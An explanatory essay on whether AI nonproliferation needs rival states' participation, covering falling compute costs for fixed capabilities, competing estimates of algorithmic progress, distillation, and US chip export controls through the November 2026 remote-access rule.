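# Falling AGI training costs and the argument that nonproliferation needs rival states

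## The argument and the terms it uses

In the debate over artificial intelligence, nonproliferation means keeping the most dangerous AI systems from spreading to states and groups that do not yet have them. The main tool so far has been export controls. The United States restricts the sale to China of its best AI chips and of the machines that make such chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to remote use of the chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

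According to one argument, the United States and its allies can keep anyone in China from building dangerous AI by withholding chips, but only for a while. The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling and China's own chip industry keeps improving, so eventually only the Chinese government will be able to stop people there from building it. The parts of this argument come largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

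### Compute, capability and the chip supply

Training compute is the total number of calculations a laboratory runs to train an AI model on a large body of data. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold rise. "Compute" alone can be used more loosely, as when the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies it to a laboratory's chips, data centres and electricity.

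Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. Nearly every proposal to limit AI therefore concentrates on training, because once a dangerous model exists, anyone with a copy and a modest machine can use it.

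Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches humans across essentially all cognitive work, though there is no agreed test for it, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds them. A fixed capability is a level of ability held constant over the years to track how the cost of reaching it changes. That cost falls as algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that better methods and data let a laboratory get more ability from each unit of training compute. A laboratory can also save compute by distillation, in which it trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

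Export controls work because advanced chips depend on a few firms. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that so few firms control that their governments can cut others off. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, identifies two chokepoints as the most constraining for China. One is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the standard way to print the most advanced chips. Chinese firms must use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method instead. The other is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need.

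### Denial and a universal regime

Denial means preventing others from building something by withholding its inputs without their consent. Outside states enforce it at the border, and the rival state has no obligations under the policy and a strong incentive to evade it. Under a universal nonproliferation regime, all relevant states, including rivals, accept the same rules, and each government enforces them on its own territory against domestic builders, meaning the companies, laboratories and research groups that develop AI there.

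Belfield proposes a middle ground, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic rules on AI, so access to chips would be the reward for joining. The scheme has the same weakness as denial, because the reward has to stay scarce and necessary. Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal.

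A universal regime still involves denial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the full text of a treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted. The treaty keeps export controls on states that don't join.

### The six steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some level of AI capability is dangerous enough that careless builders must not reach it anywhere.
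2. The compute needed to reach that level falls over time.
3. The compute available inside a state subject to denial rises over time.
4. At some date, therefore, builders in that state have enough compute to reach the dangerous level, and denial stops working there.
5. After that date only a body that can find and stop projects inside the territory can prevent them, and that body is the territorial state.
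6. Nonproliferation that lasts therefore needs that state's participation.

Step 1 is a judgment about danger, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Barnett counts as dangerous any system that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop such a system, or be modified into either. Scher and colleagues focus on superintelligence, which they think would threaten everyone no matter who built it or where, because nobody knows how to make such a system keep to human purposes. Step 1 assumes only that some builder somewhere would be careless enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Chinese laboratories are more careless than American ones.

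For step 2, Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the number of calculations needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for five years, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 of the same chips running for the same time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that if governments controlled compute alone, progress "would still continue via advances in data and algorithms."

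One objection to step 2 is that the advances that make a given model cheaper also make larger models better, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), so whoever has the most compute also moves ahead. That is true, and it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to stay in front, but it does not affect the argument as stated, because the dangerous level in step 1 is fixed. If a certain ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable model in California does not make it more expensive to train a model with that ability in Shenzhen. The more capable model might help defend against the other one, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

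Step 3 also makes it easy to confuse relative and absolute amounts. Anthropic contends that the gap in compute between the two countries appears to be widening, and that little evidence suggests China's chipmakers will challenge the American lead. Step 3 could still hold, because it depends on whether the total compute inside China grows, and China can add chips every year while falling further behind. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that countries could eventually build their own chip industries and so remove the control that the present supply chain allows. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that further controls on compute will add to adversaries' incentive to develop an alternative. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its large chip programmes years before the controls existed.

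Either step 2 or step 3 can also lead to step 4 without the other. If a denied state's stock of chips never grew, the requirement would still fall to that level. If algorithms stopped improving, a growing stock would still approach the fixed requirement, though more slowly. Denial could prevent step 4 only if it kept the stock near zero or both trends stalled.

The argument assumes that the date in step 4 exists, but nobody can identify it in practice because nobody knows how much training compute the dangerous level requires. Barnett warns that governments may learn they have passed such a point only afterwards. States would also reach it at different times, starting with those that have large data centres.

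The argument depends most on step 5. A government can require companies to report large training runs, send auditors into data centres, track electricity use, interview researchers and, if necessary, arrest them. Foreign governments can do some of this from a distance, but with less reach. However, a covert project, meaning one hidden from other states or from an inspectorate, may also escape its own government's notice, and in some cases the government will be running it. In those cases, participation means that the state restrains itself, which is harder for outsiders to confirm than the closure of a private laboratory.

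### The assumption about time

Step 6 follows from steps 1 to 5 only with a further, usually unstated premise that prevention has to last beyond the date in step 4. If denial works in China until 2033, someone who only needs to get through the early 2030s has no reason to go past step 4.

The two camps disagree about this. MIRI's researchers want to hold off superintelligence for as long as it takes to learn how to control it, perhaps decades, so a barrier that lasts several years is too short for them. Scher and colleagues therefore claim that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if America and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up, likely in a couple of years. The campaign group PauseAI also asks for a treaty that China would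 sign, in a statement reproduced in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

Anthropic has a different goal for denial. In its paper, the company aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in 2028, which by its own estimate means China would have the same abilities in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has a commercial interest in the policy, but its position is coherent, because its main fear is that an authoritarian government will get these abilities first. A delay addresses that fear, though it would not address a fear of anyone getting them at all.

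### What participation can mean

In step 6, participating means stopping dangerous AI projects on one's own territory. A state can do this in three ways, which differ in how much others learn from them.

A state may restrict AI development for its own reasons. Barnett and Scher consider a case in which the United States, with a large enough lead, pauses its AI laboratories on its own. They think this might suffice for a short time but would be unstable over a long one, since other countries would keep advancing. Belfield describes milder versions, in which governments require developers to notify them of large training runs because they want to know what is happening within their own borders. Such restraint needs no negotiation, but the government can end it whenever it changes its mind, and other countries may be slow to find out.

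Rival powers can also restrain each other through a tacit understanding, without signing an agreement. In the scenario that Barnett and Scher call Threat of Sabotage, each power slows its own AI projects because it expects the other to attack them if they go too far. This lasts only while each side can see the other's projects and is able to damage them, and Barnett and Scher doubt that either condition can be relied on.

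A verified agreement requires the most of rival states. Gan's example is Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in clusters open to audit. Barnett cites the START treaties as some precedent for such inspections, because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

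Step 6 strictly requires only that the territorial state do the work of nonproliferation, so any of these arrangements would satisfy it. But a government that holds back its own industry for years will want to know that its rival is doing the same. It cannot learn that from goodwill or silence, so it has a reason to want a verified arrangement.

### The same reasoning from Beijing

Most of the literature looks at China from an American point of view, but the argument also applies in reverse. Gan's model has an unnamed leader and follower, each afraid of what the other will do if it stops. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American laboratory was about to build something catastrophic, they could not stop it by withholding chips, because the firms that control the chokepoints are in the United States and in allied economies such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. For China, the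 date in step 4 has already passed for American builders, and only Washington can halt them.

So each state needs the other to participate, even though only one of them has much ability to deny. An American reader who thinks China obviously cannot be trusted to police its own laboratories should expect a Chinese reader to think the same of the United States.

### Where critics push back

Supporters of export controls reply that delay is enough, because the country that leads through the decisive years can use the time to build defences and set the rules. Others hold that force can be used instead of agreement, through sabotage or an American national project powerful enough to control AI development everywhere. Sceptics of treaties object that a joint regime would fail too, since falling costs help a member that cheats as much as an outsider denied the technology. The rival may also refuse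 to join. Scher and colleagues themselves judged that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

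## How fast the cost of a given AI capability falls

Step 2 of the argument is that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls over time. The evidence leaves little doubt that it does, but the rate is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists published estimates ranging from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold fall each year, including their error margins.

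### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The largest training runs get more expensive every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. Laboratories pay for this because more compute still makes models more capable.

Reproducing an old AI result gets cheaper over time. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and training it cost $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calculates that the cost fell 600-fold, or halved every nine months.

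Both trends affect when a capability that nobody has reached yet can be built. Suppose a dangerous system would take 100 times the compute of today's largest run. If that requirement fell threefold a year while the leader's budget grew 4.1-fold, the gap would shrink about twelvefold a year, and the leader could build the system in a little under two years. A builder limited to today's largest run would have to wait a little over four years for the requirement to fall far enough at the same rate. The leader's budget therefore has a large effect on when anyone first builds the system. How soon poorer builders can follow depends on how fast the compute requirement for a given capability falls, which is the rate used in step 2.

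### What makes the requirement fall

Developers have improved the methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The biggest change came in 2017 with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it cut the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50. Another gain came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Byrnes guesses that all the other changes to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year.

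Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that most of the improvement compute does not explain comes from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, supports his claim. It trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

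The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were training classifiers to select the pages most likely to improve a model. The team warns that large models may gain less from this filtering, because they have spare capacity to handle poor text, and that there is a limit to how much filtering the same internet can help.

After pretraining, developers train a model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from this later stage. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved performance about as much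 as using ten times the pretraining compute. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer, so developers spend part of their training savings on running them.

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of training a model without changing the number of calculations needed. Byrnes uses an Epoch AI figure that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computation each year, or a factor of six over the seven years between GPT-2 and nanochat. He splits the remaining hundredfold drop in cost into better learning methods (a factor of 5), engineering that gets more work out of each chip (2.5) and better data (8), but says he did not check the split closely. For a state that is denied chips, the price matters less than the number of calculations, because a laboratory that cannot buy chips gains nothing when they get cheaper.

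Distillation requires a stronger model that someone else has already built. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3 percent of the training compute, though that figure excludes the compute Google had already spent on BERT. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to extract Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is uncertain how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Epoch AI thinks it would help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less compute, but also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation is only part of how Chinese models catch up.

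The ability to copy stronger models matters for the choice between denial and a universal regime. If an American company builds a dangerous system and sells access to it, a Chinese laboratory can use the system's answers to help copy it with fewer chips. The company can limit who may use the model, but the limit has to hold against customers who hide their identity. If every state stopped short of the dangerous level, there would be no stronger model to learn from, and the number of chips needed to reach that level would fall more slowly.

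### How researchers measure the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold fall each year. The estimate comes from relating language models' accuracy to their size, training data and date. Most later work starts from this figure, and Scher and colleagues use it in their draft treaty. It covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

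Measuring later progress is harder because models outgrow each test within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Each model gets a capability number and each test a difficulty number, and the difference between them predicts the model's score. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

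C = k log F + b

The equation C = k ln F + b relates a model's capability C to its training compute F. The slope k is the capability gained for each unit increase in ln F, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Estimating k required groups of models that shared a recipe and differed only in size. Three such families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the requirement fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

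That result depends heavily on k, because k is a divisor in an exponent. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues do not know why the two differ. Their full range is from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

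MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, takes a more direct approach. Scher fixed a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests, and found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. He used a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell each year. Across scores from 5 to 60, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was close to 60-fold. For the coming year, he expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

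Epoch AI's survey gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Its author cautions that this guess could easily change. The newest estimate, from the Dwarkesh Podcast team, is also the lowest. The team found that improvements in training recipes and data together cut the compute needed only 1.57-fold a year, for models much smaller than commercial ones.

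The table applies these rates to GPT-4, which took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train and came out in March 2023. It gives the compute that a model of the same ability would need three years later, and how long that requirement would take to fall a hundredfold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | GPT-4's level after three years | Hundredfold fall takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57× | 5×10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years |
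| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 7×10²³ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 9×10²² FLOP | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2×10²² FLOP | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 5×10²¹ FLOP | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 9×10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.1 years |

### Comparison with real models

The last row is not credible for GPT-4, because it would mean that a developer in March 2026 could match GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2. Scher's own data also point to a slower fall at this level. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index he used, and the compute needed to reach a score of 20 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. The total fall was about 150-fold, to roughly 10²³ FLOP by the summer of 2025. This is still much faster than the threefold trend.

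Developers rarely publish their training compute, least of all for the leading models of 2026, so open models from 2025 provide the best check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in September 2025, was trained on an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and scored 65.9 on the same index. Scher also compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. Over a longer period the change looks slower. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, and the newer model's better score on a general knowledge test implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

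Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, about the level of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, using 1.9×10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of that model's compute. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic who thought his method unreliable forecast 3×10²³ FLOP, a thirteenfold fall. The two forecasts were closer than the dispute over method had suggested. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so its current scores do not show which forecast was more accurate.

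### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI separates catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute, from frontier progress, meaning how much the leaders would improve through better methods alone if their compute stayed the same. Catch-up should usually be faster, because followers know the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate, because a distilled model's training compute does not include the compute used to train its teacher. Scher kept them in, since later developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. For a state under denial, Scher's choice fits better once someone else has built the dangerous system. Until then, the slower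 frontier rate applies.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. Newer developers may train with the tests in mind, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models raise their scores by using more compute per answer, which training FLOP doesn't include. Scher accepts that the first two problems are real limitations but worries less about the third, because running a model usually costs little compared with the budgets of the people he is concerned about.

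Scher's line for a score of 45 is an outlier, falling almost 30,000-fold a year. The American company xAI reached that score first with Grok 3, a very large run, and about a week later Anthropic reached it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, apparently using much less compute. Methods did not improve that much in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another expensive model, Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer of his two figures.

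The older threefold estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate may be as much as nine times slower. Byrnes suspects that a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts some hardware gains twice. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because a larger number of chips is harder to connect, and then restores that efficiency through better engineering, Amodei might call that an algorithmic gain, while Byrnes would call it more compute. Byrnes concedes that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it than he does.

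Once a developer has reached a given AI capability, a three- to tenfold yearly fall in its cost fits the evidence better than a much slower or faster one, though the true rate could lie outside that range.

### Whether small builders get the gains

The rates in the table are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of compute on small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it does not hold for the most important methods.

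Researchers tried to explain the finding that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In some experiments, they changed single components of a small transformer and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

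They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage at about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The transformer and the 2022 correction to model size together account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, they estimate that a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give chips in the same time.

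A builder with few chips therefore cannot count on the savings that large laboratories get, and the compute needed for a given capability should fall more slowly as it shrinks. That is another reason not to extrapolate a trend from 10²⁵ FLOP down to 10²⁰. This limit matters less for a state with large data centres. If the first AGI took 10²⁷ FLOP, the requirement could fall a thousandfold to 10²⁴, where training runs still get nearly all of the transformer's advantage. The finding is a better reason to doubt that a terrorist group will train AGI on a rack of chips than to doubt that China could train it under export controls.

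The switch from LSTMs to transformers also cannot explain much of the fall in cost since 2023. GPT-4 was already a transformer, so anyone who matched it in 2025 saved nothing by giving up LSTMs. Most of the saving must have come from better data, post-training, distillation and smaller design changes. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training.

Researchers disagree about how much the result shows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it conclusive evidence against the usual model, in which better methods multiply the value of any amount of compute. An appendix describes an extreme alternative in which better methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. If something like that were true, even a sudden leap in methods would barely help a developer with few chips. Epoch AI is more cautious because the LSTM experiments stopped below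 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³ FLOP.

If a method shows its value only on large runs, a laboratory that cannot do large runs may never notice it, so denying a rival compute could slow its research as well as its training. The rival can still use what others publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with little compute catch up with those with more as improvements spread through the field. Secret methods and private data would slow them down, perhaps substantially, but in the model they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. This holds even when some gains depend on scale.

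### A new kind of AI, and the brain

Byrnes doubts that language models have become more efficient at anything like the speed usually claimed, but he expects a different kind of AI, which nobody has built, to eventually replace them. It would not draw its abilities from a large body of training data, and an efficient implementation could get from a random starting point to AGI with very little compute. If he is right, the compute needed for AGI would drop suddenly when someone found the method. That drop could not have been predicted from yearly rates of improvement, and a stock of chips too small to train a modern language model might be enough for AGI.

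The human brain is the main reason to take this possibility seriously. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at that rate a person learns a language, a profession and everything else they know by age thirty with something like 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for any training run under their treaty.

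The comparison is loose because Carlsmith's estimate is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The 10²⁴ figure also leaves out the computation evolution used over hundreds of millions of years to produce the structure a newborn's brain already has. The figure isn't a strict minimum either, since engineers might find a design more efficient than the brain. The brain does show that general intelligence can run and learn on modest hardware, but the falling cost of language models is little evidence of whether anyone will find the software.

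### The requirement for AGI itself

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* builds on the idea that a large enough language model could write text nobody could tell from a human expert's, and could then do the expert's work. Epoch AI treats the compute this would take as an upper bound, because a model might be able to do the work well before its writing passed such a test. In 2023 Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) and Tamay Besiroglu used this approach to estimate that training a model able to match human scientists would take about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly five billion times as much as GPT-4.

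Nobody knows where between 10²⁴ and 10³⁵ the compute requirement for AGI lies, or whether language models can reach AGI at all. The requirement would take eleven years to fall from the higher figure to the lower at tenfold a year, and 23 years at threefold a year. Uncertainty about the starting point can therefore shift the date at which denial fails by more than the choice between those two rates does. Because of this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues set the limit in their treaty below the compute of several models that were already in use.

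## How export controls limit compute, and what still gets through

Cheaper training helps a laboratory in China only if it has chips to train on, and the United States has tried to limit China's access to them since October 2022. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5 percent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. That figure excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent.

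### The supply chain step by step

American companies, above all Nvidia, lead in AI chip design, but design alone is a weak chokepoint because Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies design their own AI chips. Nvidia's CUDA software is harder to replace. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that most large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA to train their models.

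Most chip designers own no factory and rely on a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The United States can set rules for TSMC because it claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and chip-packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because the US government has approved the designer. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, foreign foundries immediately became less willing to do advanced work for Chinese designers, who must increasingly rely on Chinese foundries such as SMIC.

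Export controls also limit the machines SMIC can buy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and the controls have kept them out of China. Chinese foundries can still make fairly advanced chips with older DUV machines, many of which they already own, so servicing matters as well as sales. In October 2022 the United States forced the American toolmakers Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. According to Rhodium Group, as of early 2025 Japan and the Netherlands had restricted spare parts and upgrades but still let their companies service installed machines. Those companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly take over the work, and the companies would no longer see what Chinese factories were doing.

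SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Washington restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. Huawei's AI chips depended entirely on Korean supplies, but newspapers had reported the planned restrictions six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to build a stockpile.

The best-known export controls cover finished chips. A company needs a US licence to send China any AI chip above set performance limits, even if a factory in Taiwan made it. Nvidia and AMD sell most of the chips that Chinese buyers want, so Washington deals mainly with two American firms on these controls.

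The last step is renting, which lets a customer use a chip in someone else's data centre. American cloud companies again hold most of the supply. King, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that they own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Until November 2026, the United States put few limits on who could rent chips from them or anyone else.

### From October 2022 to licensed H200 sales

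The October 2022 controls restricted chips according to their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as its A100 and H100 but slower connections. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then closed this loophole.

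Nvidia next designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth, making it poor for training models but good for running finished ones. China bought about 1.5 million of them before April 2025, when Washington required a licence for the H20 too. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but by then Beijing had its own reasons to limit purchases and restricted H20 imports.

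In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. Eighteen countries would have had nearly free access to the chips, China and other states under a US arms embargo would have had almost none, and all other countries would have faced caps and conditions. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it was never enforced.

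The Trump administration then relaxed the limits on sales to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips no more powerful, case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule caps a chip's total shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments to US customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. King adds that licences reportedly allow each Chinese customer up to 75,000 chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

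### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released its remote access rule in mid-November with an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes the note as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in a restricted country. TPP is the US government's measure of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as 24 states under a US arms embargo,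 including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau. The provision also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

Several details make this provision harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that separate data centres count as one if their operator links them to share work. The rule covers customers in unrestricted countries who train models for a Chinese company. It also applies to chips already abroad, so an operator needs a licence when it starts serving a large Chinese customer, even if it bought its hardware years earlier. If a data centre will not tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier must assume they include customers the rule covers. An operator with an American parent company is not exempt from this part of the rule.

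The rule exempts computing that a company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products to shoppers, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images or code. For everything else, officials will decide licence applications case by case.

A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington considers chips likely to be diverted to restricted users. It applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports listing the product, quantity and parties. According to National Law Review (2026), officials will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement.

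The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The control on weights would have given the United States a legal basis for reviewing where companies sent their most advanced closed models, though it would not have stopped theft.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Many may be in the middle of long contracts. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity that large cloud companies were building in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, at a cost of more than $21 billion, under contracts of five to seven years.

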